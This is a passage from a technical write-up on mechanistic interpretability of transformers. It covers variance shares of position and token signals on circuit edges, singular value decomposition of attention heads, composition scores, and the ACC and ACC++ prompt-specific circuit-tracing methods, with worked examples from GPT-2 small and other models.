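Inverting the token signal in the S-Inhibition output lowers the logit difference by 1.98 on average, which is 56% of the baseline of 3.55. Labeling the output "position" based on the shares of variance alone might therefore overlook a signal with a large effect.

The token's share looks so much smaller because variance squares the effects. Inverting position has about 2.3 times the effect of inverting the token, and squaring turns that into a ratio of about 5.5. The actual ratio of the shares is higher, at 8.2, because a third of the values come from prompts with random names, where the token signal has almost no effect. If we drop those values and keep only the original and inverted signals, the token's share rises to 14.8% and position's falls to 85.1%, even though GPT-2 small itself is unchanged.

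Investigators should therefore report the size of each effect in the original units, along with its share of the variance. Ignoring every share below 15%, for example, would discard the token signal with either set of prompts.

Rare signals get an especially small share of the variance. Suppose one signal varies on every prompt with a standard deviation of 1, and another is present on only 1% of prompts, where it shifts the output by 3. The rare signal accounts for about 8% of the variance, although it usually has the larger effect when it is present.

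### Variance written and variance read

A writer can put most of its variance in directions that the reader barely uses. Suppose a writer sends position in one direction with a standard deviation of 3, and token identity in a perpendicular direction with a standard deviation of 1. The variances are 9 and 1, so position accounts for 90% of the variance the writer sends. Suppose the reader then multiplies the position direction by 0.1 and the identity direction by 1. The standard deviations become 0.3 and 1, and the variances 0.09 and 1, so position accounts for only about 8% of the variance the reader receives, and identity for 92%.

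This edge would appear to carry mainly position signals if judged by the writer's output, and mainly identity signals if judged by the reader's input. The second description is better because an edge's signals are, by definition, the ones that change what the reader does.

Calculating the read shares takes little extra work. If $M$ is the matrix by which the reader multiplies its input, the main effects it receives are $M\alpha_a$ and $M\beta_b$, and the first factor's share is

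$$\frac{\langle \|M\alpha\|^2 \rangle}{\langle \|M(y-\mu)\|^2 \rangle}$$

Real heads amplify some kinds of information more than others. In their arithmetic model, Altabaa and colleagues multiplied learned embeddings by the OV matrices of the first-layer head groups and compared the vectors' lengths before and after. Embeddings of variable names became about 15 times as long, while those for syntax, operations and numerical values became about 5 times as long. Because variance scales with the square of length, variable names would end up with roughly nine times the variance of any of the other three that started with the same variance. The heads are therefore copying the variable's name rather than its value, which the model retrieves in the second layer.

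For an edge into a head's queries, the investigator can also measure the effect on the attention score. But the score also depends on the keys. On normal IOI prompts, a correct signal favours the IO name whichever name comes first, so the Name Mover's preference for IO over S1 is about equally positive for both name orders. Name order then appears to have no main effect, even if the head relies on it completely. To avoid this, the investigator takes the keys from one original prompt and changes only the writer's output, as in the patching experiments.

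Letting queries and keys vary together can also produce an interaction even when the writer's output has none. If the query depends on one factor and the key on another, their product can depend on the combination of the two factors.

### Position and content in vision transformers

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies these products directly in two image models of the same size, a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images and DINOv2, trained on unlabelled ones. Each has 12 layers and divides an image into small patches (196 in ViT-B/16 and 256 in DINOv2), which play the role of tokens in a language model. The paper examines whether one patch attends to another because of where it is or what it shows.

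The method uses 5,000 ImageNet images and splits the vector for each patch into three parts. The overall mean is the average over all images and patches. The position part is the average over all images at one patch location, minus the overall mean. The rest is called content.

This method has no separate interaction term. If a dog's face at the top of an image has a different effect from the same face at the bottom, beyond what the position average explains, that difference counts as content, as does any other property that varies between images. The method builds on the language-model decomposition in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers*, which has a context average and a separate remainder.

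As a check, the study trained linear classifiers to identify a patch's location from its vector. On the full vectors, they were almost perfect in early layers and about 20% accurate in the deepest ones. On the content part alone, they did no better than chance. The study takes this as evidence that the split removed position, but a linear classifier could hardly have done better. Subtracting each location's average makes all the averages equal, so the best linear classifier fitted to the images that supplied the averages ignores its input. The content part could still carry position in another form, for example if patches near the edge of an image vary less than patches in the centre. A nonlinear classifier tested on new images would be a more demanding check.

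The second stage works out how these parts affect attention. Write $m$ for the overall mean, $p_i$ for the position part at patch $i$ and $c_i$ for its content. The score between patches $i$ and $j$, before scaling, is

$$(m + p_i + c_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\,(m + p_j + c_j)$$

Multiplying this out gives nine terms, such as the one that pairs the query patch's content with the key patch's position. Singular value decomposition, which the next section explains, divides each head's QK matrix into 64 channels. The study measures the squared size, or energy, of every term in every channel. It ignores which part came from the query and which from the key, which reduces the nine kinds of pair to six.

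In both models, most of the energy is in content–content and content–position pairs, especially in later layers. DINOv2 has more of its energy in content–position pairs than ViT-B/16 does at every layer. The study also finds that most individual channels specialise in one kind of interaction, which suggests that a head with several signal types may still have a separate channel for each. These results appear only in plots, so exact shares are unavailable.

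The method's definitions make some of these findings more likely. The method counts everything that the position average does not explain as content, so part of content's lead may come from interaction or other signals. The energies also include terms that cannot affect how a head divides its attention among patches. For example, the softmax cancels any term in which the key contributes only the overall mean.

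The evidence for specialised channels has another weakness. The study rescales each kind of interaction so that its energy adds up to one within a head. If it compares the kinds using these rescaled values, as the appendix suggests, a channel whose energy is mostly content can still look positional because it has an unusually large share of the head's small amount of position energy.

### Moves and time in a grid-walking model

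*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports a much cleaner separation in a much smaller model. The data are random walks on a square grid. Each token is a step left, right, up or down, and in the simplest version the walker must be back at its starting point after 20 steps. A transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained on sequences of up to eight steps, predicts the next step.

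The study examined the vector that the head would copy from each earlier token, after the value and output matrices. There are two factors, the move and its place in the sequence. In the first layer these two fully determine the vector, so there is no residual. The vectors fit this formula very closely:

$$w(c, i) \approx b + a_c + p_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $a_c$ depends only on the move $c$, and $p_i$ depends only on the move's place $i$. The interaction accounts for less than 0.002% of the variance. This figure comes from one model, but the same additive pattern appeared in the study's other transformers, which had one or two layers, one or two heads, and other rules for the walks.

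The tiny percentage is less surprising than it looks, because the token and position vectors start out as a sum, and the value and output matrices are linear and so preserve sums. Only layer normalisation could mix the two, and in this model it evidently mixes them very little. The same result can't be assumed for heads in later layers, because MLPs may already have combined the signals in their input.

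The next step in the grid model shows why an additive output can still carry several signals. The head attends about equally to all the moves so far, so it averages their vectors. The average of the $a_c$ terms gives the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. The average of the $p_i$ terms depends only on the number of steps and is roughly proportional to its logarithm. The head's output therefore contains both place and time, and the best prediction depends on both. The next MLP may use both signals from the head, but it could also get the time from the position vector already in the stream.

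The grid-walker result and the vision-transformer study both concern what passes between tokens within a head. The vision study looks at how one head matches queries with keys, and the grid study looks at what one head copies from each token. An edge between two heads runs from the first head's output, which already combines information from different tokens, to the second head's queries, keys or values. Measuring signal shares on that edge would require applying the second head's weights to the first head's output, which neither study does.

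### Factors that vary together, and signals nobody named

In ordinary text, properties rarely vary independently. Suppose position and token identity each shift an output by plus or minus 1, and the two shifts have the same sign on 90% of prompts. The total variance is 3.6. If position is fitted first, it accounts for 3.24 of that, or 90%, and identity accounts for the remaining 10%. Fitting identity first reverses the shares. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows that the two effects are equally large.

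A balanced design removes this problem for the factors it includes, but not for a property that always changes along with one of them. With the original IOI templates, for instance, analysis of variance would attribute any signal about the word after the name to position. Separating the two requires new templates rather than more calculation on the old prompts.

An unnamed signal adds to the residual if it varies independently of the factors, but not if it always changes with one of them or never varies. So a large residual is a good reason to look for another signal, but a small one is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

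### Shares by source and instability across prompts

Another set of percentages in circuit research also adds up to 100, but it divides a reader's input by where it came from. *Circuit Fingerprints* calculates such shares for attention heads in models including GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-1B. For the keys of a reader $j$, the share of writer $i$ is

$$R_{i\to j} = \frac{\Delta o_i \cdot u}{\Delta r \cdot u}$$

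Here $\Delta o_i$ is the change in the writer's output between two contrasting prompts, and $\Delta r$ is the change in the whole residual stream at the reader's layer. The direction $u$ comes from running the two possible answers through the model on their own, taking the difference between their keys in the reader, and mapping that difference back into the residual stream through the reader's key weights. The shares add up to one because the change in the stream is the sum of the changes in the writers' outputs.

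A writer with a share of 60% supplies 60% of the change along $u$. That change could carry information about position, identity or both. These shares are computed without squaring, so they can be negative or greater than one. Two writers that partly cancel might have shares of 1.5 and −0.5, which could not happen with variance shares in a balanced design.

An investigator could calculate the source shares for prompt pairs that differ only in position, then for pairs that differ only in identity. This would show which writers supply each signal. But the shares for each signal would sum to one, so they would not show which signal is stronger on a given edge.

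Researchers also use "variance" to describe how much circuits change across prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of edges in GPT-2 small on individual prompts from the IOI task and from a task about comparing years. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

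They then repeated circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of each dataset (bootstrapping). Across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks, an average of 56.1% of the edges in at least one of two circuits were in both. This overlap was about 80% when they paraphrased the prompts instead.

An edge can vary in importance from prompt to prompt even if it carries only one type of signal. For example, an edge that carries only token identity could have a strong effect for some names and a weak one for others. An edge that carries both position and identity could have a stable importance score if it sends them in the same proportions on every prompt. To find out what causes the variation, investigators need prompts in which they control these properties.

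The results also call for caution about variance shares, which are likewise estimated from a limited set of prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit changes over at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling it stable. An investigator can similarly resample the base sentences, keeping all versions of each sentence together so that the design stays balanced, and report the range of each signal's share. If a 10% token share ranges from 8% to 12%, the estimate is fairly precise, but if it ranges from 0% to 30%, the prompts are too few or too varied to settle whether the edge carries a token signal.

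## Finding possible channels in the weights

Counterfactual prompts and variance shares can miss a signal that no one has thought to name. The weights are the same for every prompt, so an investigator can search them, without naming any signals first, for directions along which an edge could pass information. But the weights only show what an edge can carry, and the model may never send it.

### Singular value decomposition

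Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into components that each read along one direction and write along another. Take this small matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For an input $(a, b)$, the outputs are $2(a+b)$ and $b-a$. The matrix measures the sum of the inputs and writes it to the first coordinate, and it measures their difference and writes that to the second. The decomposition makes this explicit:

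$$M = 2.83 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix} + 1.41 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the input directions and the columns are the output directions. All have length one, and the directions within each set are perpendicular to each other. The numbers 2.83 and 1.41 are the singular values, which give the strength of each component.

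Every matrix can be split this way. The OV matrix of a head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 components, usually numbered from 0 in order of decreasing singular value. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the method to CLIP, an image-and-text model, and interprets each component of an OV matrix as a pair of directions, one the head reads from and one it writes to.

In a QK matrix, both directions read. Before scaling, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

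$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_n \sigma_n \,(q_n^{\top} x_i)(k_n^{\top} x_j)$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the singular value, $q_n$ the query direction and $k_n$ the key direction. A component affects the score only if the stream at $i$ has some extent along $q_n$ and the stream at $j$ has some along $k_n$.

### Scoring the link between two heads

Elhage and colleagues' composition score measures how well a writer's output directions line up with a reader's input directions. If $W$ is the writer's OV matrix and $R$ is the reader's matrix, the score is

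$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

Here $R$ is $W_{QK}$ for K-composition, its transpose for Q-composition, and $W_{OV}$ for V-composition. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* rewrites the score in a form that shows what it averages:

$$C^2 = \sum_{m,n} r_m\, w_n \cos^2\theta_{mn}$$

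The weight $r_m$ is component $m$'s share of the reader's squared singular values, $w_n$ is the same for the writer's component $n$, and $\theta_{mn}$ is the angle between the two components' directions. For two heads in GPT-2 small, the average covers 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of directions, so one strong link can easily have little effect on it.

Suppose, for example, that all 64 singular values are equal in both heads, and that one output direction of the writer perfectly matches one input direction of the reader, while all the other directions are unrelated. The match adds only 1/4,096 to $C^2$, so the score is 0.039, compared with 0.036 for two heads with no link. Scoring each of the writer's components separately against the whole reader makes the link obvious, because the matching component gets 0.125 and the others about 0.036.

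An investigator studying a single edge can also decompose the product $RW$. Its largest components are the edge's strongest channels, since they depend on both the writer and the reader.

### Channels in the name-picking circuit

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) introduced this component-by-component scoring and tried it on pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had linked. The whole-matrix scores of these pairs were not reliably higher than those of random heads. But after decomposition, component 2 of the S-Inhibition head L8H6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average with the Name Mover L9H9.

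| Edge | Composition | Outstanding components | What they seem to carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each S-Inhibition head to L9H9 | Q | one per head | which name to avoid, by its order |
| Duplicate Token head L3H0 to the S-Inhibition heads | V | two | whether a token is a repeat |
| Previous Token head L4H11 to induction head L5H5 | K | none | not identified |

The last row is the textbook induction edge. Its expected signal is token identity, which takes many directions to represent, and this may be why no single component stands out. Searching for isolated peaks suits signals with only a few possible values.

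To test the channels into L9H9, Merullo and colleagues set individual singular values to zero and ran the edited model on IOI prompts. They measured L9H9's attention to the IO name minus its attention to S1. Removing the highest-scoring component from a single head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although L7H3's component had little effect.

They also tried keeping only one component in each S-Inhibition head. The attention difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring component in each head, and to 0.04 when they kept component 0, which has the largest singular value. So the components a head writes most strongly are not necessarily the ones that matter to a given head that reads its output. The drop from 0.7 to 0.3 also suggests that these edges carry useful information outside their highest-scoring channels.

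One experiment tested what a single channel carries by replacing the whole output of L8H10 with multiples of the output direction of its component 1. It used 200 prompts, half with each name order. Negative multiples made L9H9 avoid the first name and positive multiples made it avoid the second, whichever names they were. The replacement vector contained no information about the names, so this direction can control which position L9H9 avoids without any token information.

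Mueller and colleagues' best assignment of whole heads matched L8H10 to the token variable, but one of the head's components controls position. If other components carry the token and L9H9 reads them, the edge from L8H10 to L9H9 carries two signals in perpendicular directions. An investigator could check this by running the six kinds of prompt from the position-and-token experiment and measuring L8H10's output along each component.

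Merullo and colleagues also swapped the values along the S-Inhibition channels between closely matched prompts. This reduced the logit difference by 97.5% on average and reversed the model's answer 35% of the time. A reduction that large leaves the two names with nearly equal logits, so it makes sense that most answers did not flip.

The channel from L3H0 has two directions but may carry only one signal. On sequences of random tokens, the two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones. Adding vectors from the plane they span to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the S-Inhibition heads, changed which name L9H9 avoided. In the IOI experiments, S2 was always a repeat, so whether it was a repeat never varied. Patching in those experiments instead showed that Duplicate Token heads send position, which the plane could also carry.

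### Longer lists and an unexpected head

The label "first or second name" no longer fits when there are more than two candidates. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then all but one of them in a different order, and asked for the missing one. Changing a single S-Inhibition channel could move L9H9's attention only to the first or last object. Changing the channels of L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 together could also move it to objects in the middle. Each place in the list had its own region in the three-dimensional space formed by these channels, but the regions began to break up when the list reached around nine or ten objects.

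Setting the channels to the region for the correct object raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. This shows that the channels control the choice, but not that the model can use them this well unaided, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to pick the region. The result also makes the edges harder to label, since all three may carry "place in the list" but none can pick out every object alone.

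Based on the weights, component 0 of L8H3, a head outside the IOI circuit, scored higher with L9H9 than any other head's best component. In a test with verbs and nouns, L8H3 gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suited the verb, such as "book" with "read", and about 5% to nouns that did not.

The evidence that L9H9 uses this link is much weaker. Adding a large multiple of L8H3's channel to the stream raised L9H9's average attention from 9% to 12% on the token L8H3 had attended to, but the effect was inconsistent across examples. On IOI prompts, removing the component reduced the attention difference by less than 0.01. This link is the strongest into L9H9 in the weights, but its role remains unclear.

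### A map of every possible connection

Merullo and colleagues mostly began with heads whose functions they already knew. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* instead scores every connection in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three sizes of Pythia. It calls the composition score the coupling coefficient and extends it to any component that reads from or writes to the stream. This gives 18 classes of connection, including head to neuron, neuron to head, neuron to neuron, and links with the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the output matrix. GPT-2 small has about 630 million candidate connections.

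The chance baseline is the value expected if one component's directions were rotated at random while its singular values stayed fixed. In $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed one averages $1/d$. $C^2$ is a weighted average of these squared cosines, so its expected value is also exactly $1/d$, whatever the singular values. In GPT-2 small this is 1/768, which corresponds to a coefficient $C$ of about 0.036.

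Pairs of trained heads are rarely close to this baseline. For K-composition in GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs are at least two standard deviations above it and 34% are at least two below it, compared with 2% in each direction in an untrained model. For V-composition, the figures are 25% above and 65% below. Many pairs of heads therefore overlap less than expected by chance, and in the Pythia models this low overlap develops later in training than the strong couplings.

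Since nearly half of head connections score well above chance, the map compares each one with others of the same type that span the same number of layers. This comparison can still miss a narrow channel. In the example with one perfectly matched direction, the whole-matrix score is nearly eight standard deviations above chance, but the median is sixteen among the K-composition pairs in GPT-2 small that exceed chance by at least two standard deviations.

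The map's largest connected group of heads in GPT-2 small has 717 linked pairs. In 326 of these pairs (45%), the map includes more than one of the query, key and value connections. A single line between such heads would hide several routes, even if they all carry the same type of signal.

The scores are also limited in models such as Pythia, which encode position by rotating queries and keys. This puts a rotation in the middle of the QK product that depends on the distance between tokens, which Merullo and colleagues regarded as an obstacle to computing Q- and K-composition scores. The map's formula omits the rotation, so its Q- and K-scores for these models are strictly accurate only when a token attends to itself.

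### What the map finds about heads and neurons

To test whether the map identifies components that work together, the study divided GPT-2 small's heads into communities whose members have many links to one another. One community of 30 heads contains all five induction heads. Replacing the outputs of all 30 with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on repeated sequences of random tokens. Doing the same to matched random sets of heads typically removed 1.9%, and doing it to just the five induction heads removed 60.8%. The community therefore includes other heads that support copying or can take over when the induction heads are removed.

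The same experiment shows that a strong coupling is little evidence that the model uses it. Removing only L4H11, the top K-composition writer into all five induction heads, caused a drop of just 1.9%. Other heads may be able to supply the same information. The study describes its map as one of potential connections, and ablating whole heads does not show what any edge between them carries.

Neurons are simpler because each reads along one direction and writes along one direction. The coupling between two neurons is the size of the cosine between the direction one writes along and the direction the other reads along. In GPT-2 small, the map finds 140,927 neuron pairs with a cosine above 0.2, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Of these, 2,066 are at or above 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of these strongly coupled pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with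 0.03 for random pairs. The pairs are therefore active on real inputs, though shared inputs could also explain the correlation.

An edge between two neurons passes only one number at a time. If the first neuron responds to two unrelated properties, both affect that number, and this edge alone doesn't give the second neuron enough information to distinguish them. Splitting a circuit into neurons therefore does not guarantee one signal type per edge.

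Neurons also feed the induction heads, but their contribution is spread across many neurons. Averaging out the 100 neurons that couple most strongly to those heads removed only 0.6% of the copying advantage in GPT-2 small. Averaging out the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. A circuit diagram that includes only a few strong neurons would omit most of this contribution.

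### Heads as gated channels

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, from September 2026, identifies a head's channels with its singular directions. QK components act as gates for pairs of tokens, and OV components determine what the head writes. If $v_n$ is an input direction of the OV matrix and $\omega_n$ its singular value, then the length of the vector that the head would copy from position $j$, before attention weighting, is

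$$\sqrt{\sum_n \omega_n^2\,(v_n^{\top} x_j)^2}$$

The sum includes every OV component, regardless of which QK component made the head attend. A match on one property can therefore lead the head to pass on information about others. For example, a head might attend to a token because it names a holiday, and then copy its language and grammatical number as well. So even if an edge into a head's queries carries only one signal, the edges from that head's output may carry several.

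In the study, an automated tool described the top three directions of each type in every head of Llama 3.2-1B. In head 25 of layer 11, one pair of QK directions seems to match festival words with months and holidays, so "pumpkin" attends to an earlier "Halloween". Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention. Another pair in the same head seems to respond to place names. *Beyond Components* (2025) similarly reports that different directions in a single head have distinct functions (9.6).

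The intervention is better evidence than the descriptions. As the study acknowledges, automated tools can produce plausible descriptions even of random directions, and many of the singular directions scored zero. It also notes that a singular direction need not have a single meaning and that one property may be spread over several directions.

A single QK component can have two meanings. It raises the attention score when both tokens lie on the positive side of its directions, but also when both lie on the negative side, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The two sides could therefore match unrelated kinds of token pair, which describing each side separately would reveal.

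### When singular directions match the model's signals

The method is most useful if the directions it finds are the ones the model itself uses for its signals. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this in a toy model where they could see both sets of directions. The model stored 20 features, which are directions that represent properties of a token, in 10 dimensions. They trained an attention head to attend when the query token had one particular feature and the key token had another. The head's QK matrix ended up with one large singular value, and its two directions matched those two features. The two features also became perpendicular to all the others.

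In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to recognise 20 pairs of features, and all 20 pairs matched singular directions. This gives some support to methods that trace singular directions on single prompts. But the toy model's training directly rewards low interference between features, so features in a real language model may be less cleanly separated.

Franco and colleagues also proved that, for a head that detects one pair of features, the singular direction matches the feature exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the singular direction tilts away from the feature, which keeps it from picking up others. If there are just two features, 60 degrees apart, the direction that picks up only the first is 30 degrees away from it. That direction would be right for detecting the signal, but the component that writes the signal would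 store it in a different one.

Having several signals creates a more serious problem, because singular directions are always perpendicular and the directions of the model's signals may not be. Suppose a head reads two signals, $a$ and $b$, from directions 60 degrees apart without any interference, and writes them to two perpendicular directions with equal strength. The singular components of its matrix carry $a-b$ and $a+b$, with singular values of 1.41 and 0.82, so both components respond to both signals. An investigator who looked only at these components might wrongly conclude that the head mixes the two signals.

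Nearly equal singular values cause another difficulty. Compare these two matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices differ by at most 0.01 in any entry and do almost the same thing to any input. But the left matrix's singular directions lie along the axes, while the right matrix's lie at 45 degrees to them. If the singular values are exactly equal, every perpendicular pair of directions in the plane is equally valid.

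In Franco and colleagues' larger experiment, the target strengths of the 20 pairs ranged from 26 down to 7, and the learned singular values reflected this, which made the directions easy to tell apart. If all the pairs had been equally strong, the head could have detected them just as well, but singular value decomposition would not necessarily have returned the original features.

It is therefore safer to treat components with similar singular values as one block and look for signals within the subspace they span. Merullo and colleagues treat L3H0's two components as a single plane, which has this advantage. Before labeling the two directions separately, an investigator should rotate them within the plane to see whether other pairs of directions separate the prompts equally well. If they do, the evidence supports a label for the plane but not for either direction.

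## Tracing the signals used on a single prompt

The weights of two heads show which channels could connect them, but not which channels matter on a particular prompt. Gabriel Franco, Mark Crovella and colleagues at Boston University have developed three methods that identify the channels that matter by combining the weights with the model's activations on that prompt. Each method traces an attention score back to earlier components along the singular directions of the head's QK matrix, without using counterfactual prompts or patching.

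### Most of a score comes from a few directions

In GPT-2 small, most earlier heads write at least a little into the space that a later head's queries or keys read, so drawing an edge wherever there is some overlap would produce edges almost everywhere. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for a way to identify the edges that matter. An attention score in this model is a sum of 64 terms, one for each singular component of the QK matrix, and they expected only a few of these terms to matter for any given pair of tokens.

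They treated the largest set of terms that add up to zero or less as noise, and the remaining terms as signal. Suppose a score has six terms: 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The last four add up to −0.5, and including the 3 would make the total positive. So those four are noise, and the 6 and the 3 are signal.

Franco and Crovella applied the rule to 256 IOI prompts, wherever a head gave more than half its attention to one token other than the first. The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The important directions also changed with the input. They then measured how strongly each earlier head had written along these directions, which gave them a graph of the connections between heads, with the MLPs left out.

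Franco and Crovella (2025) introduced their next method, attention-causal communication (ACC), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. It looks for a small set of writers and a small subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those writers had not written to that subspace. The softmax makes this hard to calculate, because the attention on one token depends on the scores of all the others. Their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* describes the substitute they used, which is the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. This difference is linear, so it can be split among directions and among writers.

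But ACC chose the directions and the writers separately. If writer A used only direction 1 and writer B used only direction 2, ACC would select both writers and both directions, and give both edges the same two-dimensional subspace. Each edge would then appear to have two channels when it has only one.

ACC also found signals that an investigator might not have thought to test for. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B, some of these signals control attention sinks, the tokens (usually the first in the prompt) that receive a head's attention when the head has no useful information to move.

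### The ACC++ algorithm

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaced both the separate choices and the linear substitute. Their method, ACC++, works as follows for signals that reach a head through its query:

1. Run the model once on the prompt. Choose a head and a pair of tokens where the attention is high. The destination token supplies the query, and the source token supplies the key that it matches.
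2. Split the residual stream at the destination into the outputs of the earlier components, including the embedding and the MLPs.
3. Project each output onto each query-side singular direction of the head's QK matrix. Every combination of one writer and one direction is a candidate signal.
4. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the attention score of every source token.
5. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using a method called integrated gradients.
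6. Remove candidates in order, starting from the top of the ranking, and recalculate the attention after each removal. Stop when the attention on the source token falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

For signals that arrive through the keys, ACC++ uses the key-side directions and removes each candidate from all the source tokens at once. To build a whole circuit, it starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It runs these steps on each head among those components, then repeats them on the heads that supplied the signals.

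The threshold is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Franco and colleagues set $k$ to 2.5 for their main IOI experiments. With ten tokens, the threshold is therefore 25%, or 2.5 times the 10% each token would get if attention were spread evenly.

Integrated gradients deals with a problem caused by the softmax. The obvious way to rank the candidates is by the gradient, which measures how much the attention would change if a score changed slightly. But if a token already has 99% of the attention, a slight change in its score makes almost no difference, and every candidate appears unimportant. Integrated gradients instead scales all the scores up from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way:

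$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\,\Bigl(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Bigr)\,dt$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is what candidate $i$ adds to the score of token $j$, $s$ is the source token under study, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention on token $j$ when every score is multiplied by $t$. The expression in large brackets is what the candidate adds to the source token's score, minus the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all the tokens' scores. A candidate that raises every score equally therefore correctly gets zero. The candidates' values add up to the actual attention on the source token minus an even share.

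### An example with two writers and two directions

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and a head attends from the last token, "to", back to "Mary". The head has only two singular directions. A signal along direction 1 raises the score of "Mary" and lowers the score of "John" by the same amount. A signal along direction 2 raises both names equally and leaves the other eight tokens at zero. Writers A and B each write along both directions, which makes four candidates:

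| Candidate | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direction 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.36 |
| B, direction 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.27 |
| A, direction 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| B, direction 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.09 |

"Mary" has a total score of 5.5 and "John" has 0.5, so the softmax gives "Mary" 96% of the attention. The four values in the last column add up to 0.86, which is 96% minus the even share of 10%. The top two candidates add the same amount to the score of "Mary", but A's signal along direction 1 ranks higher because it also lowers the score of "John".

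Removing that candidate reduces the attention on "Mary" to 62%. Removing B's signal along direction 2 reduces it to 32%, and removing A's signal along direction 2 reduces it to 16%. This is below 25%, so ACC++ stops. Writer A now has two edges to the head, one for each direction, and B has one.

If the directions stand for "which name to avoid" and "is a name", then A's connection to the head carries two signals. B's connection appears to carry only one, but that depends on the threshold. The threshold would be 15% with $k$ at 1.5, the value Franco and colleagues used for their multilingual experiments. ACC++ would then remove the last candidate too, and B would also have two edges. So a single edge in an ACC++ circuit doesn't rule out a weaker second signal from the same writer.

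The selected set may also not be the smallest possible, because ACC++ doesn't update the ranking as it removes candidates.

### Smaller circuits

Franco and colleagues compared ACC and ACC++ on IOI and two other tasks. In the gender task the model has to choose the right pronoun for a name, and in the greater-than task it has to complete a range of years with a later year. The table gives the average number of edges in a single prompt's circuit.

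| Task | Model | ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Gender | GPT-2 small | 263 | 28 |
| Gender | Pythia-160M | 132 | 52 |
| Gender | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |
| Greater-than | Pythia-160M | 177 | 88 |

The smaller circuits match the published circuits for these tasks about as well as the ACC circuits do. On IOI prompts, removing ACC++ signals from the residual stream also affected the models' performance much more than removing random signals, even though the stream vectors kept a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99 to the originals. Many of the edges in the ACC circuits therefore seem to have been unnecessary. But 154 edges is still a lot for a single sentence, and more than the 110 edges in the circuit that Nainani and colleagues tested for the whole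 task.

### How many directions join the same two components

Franco and colleagues also report that most ACC++ signals use a single singular direction. This may not be evidence that edges carry a single signal, because each candidate is by definition one writer in one direction. If every selected candidate counts as a separate edge, every edge has one direction whatever the model does.

Franco and colleagues must have combined all the directions selected for the same writer before counting them, because otherwise the count would always be one. On that reading, the result means that when a component of the model affects a head's attention on a given prompt, it usually does so mainly along one direction. However, they show the distribution only as a plot and describe it in words as a "majority", which could mean 55% or 95%. Only the latter would make it reasonable to assume one channel per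 edge.

Even an exact share would describe only one prompt at a time. An edge that used direction 3 on one prompt and direction 7 on another would count as a one-direction edge both times. It would be more useful to know how many different directions each pair of components uses over many prompts. Franco and colleagues came close to calculating this. They traced circuits on 3,000 IOI prompts and listed every distinct edge and every distinct combination of edge and direction that appeared. Dividing the number of combinations by the number of edges would give the average number of directions per edge. They report how many of each are possible in GPT-2 small (10,296 edges and 658,944 combinations) but not how many the circuits used.

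There is some indirect evidence that edges switch directions. Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by similarity. The groups matched the prompt types more clearly when the comparison used edge–direction combinations than when it used edges alone. If each edge always used the same directions, adding them to the comparison should have made little difference.

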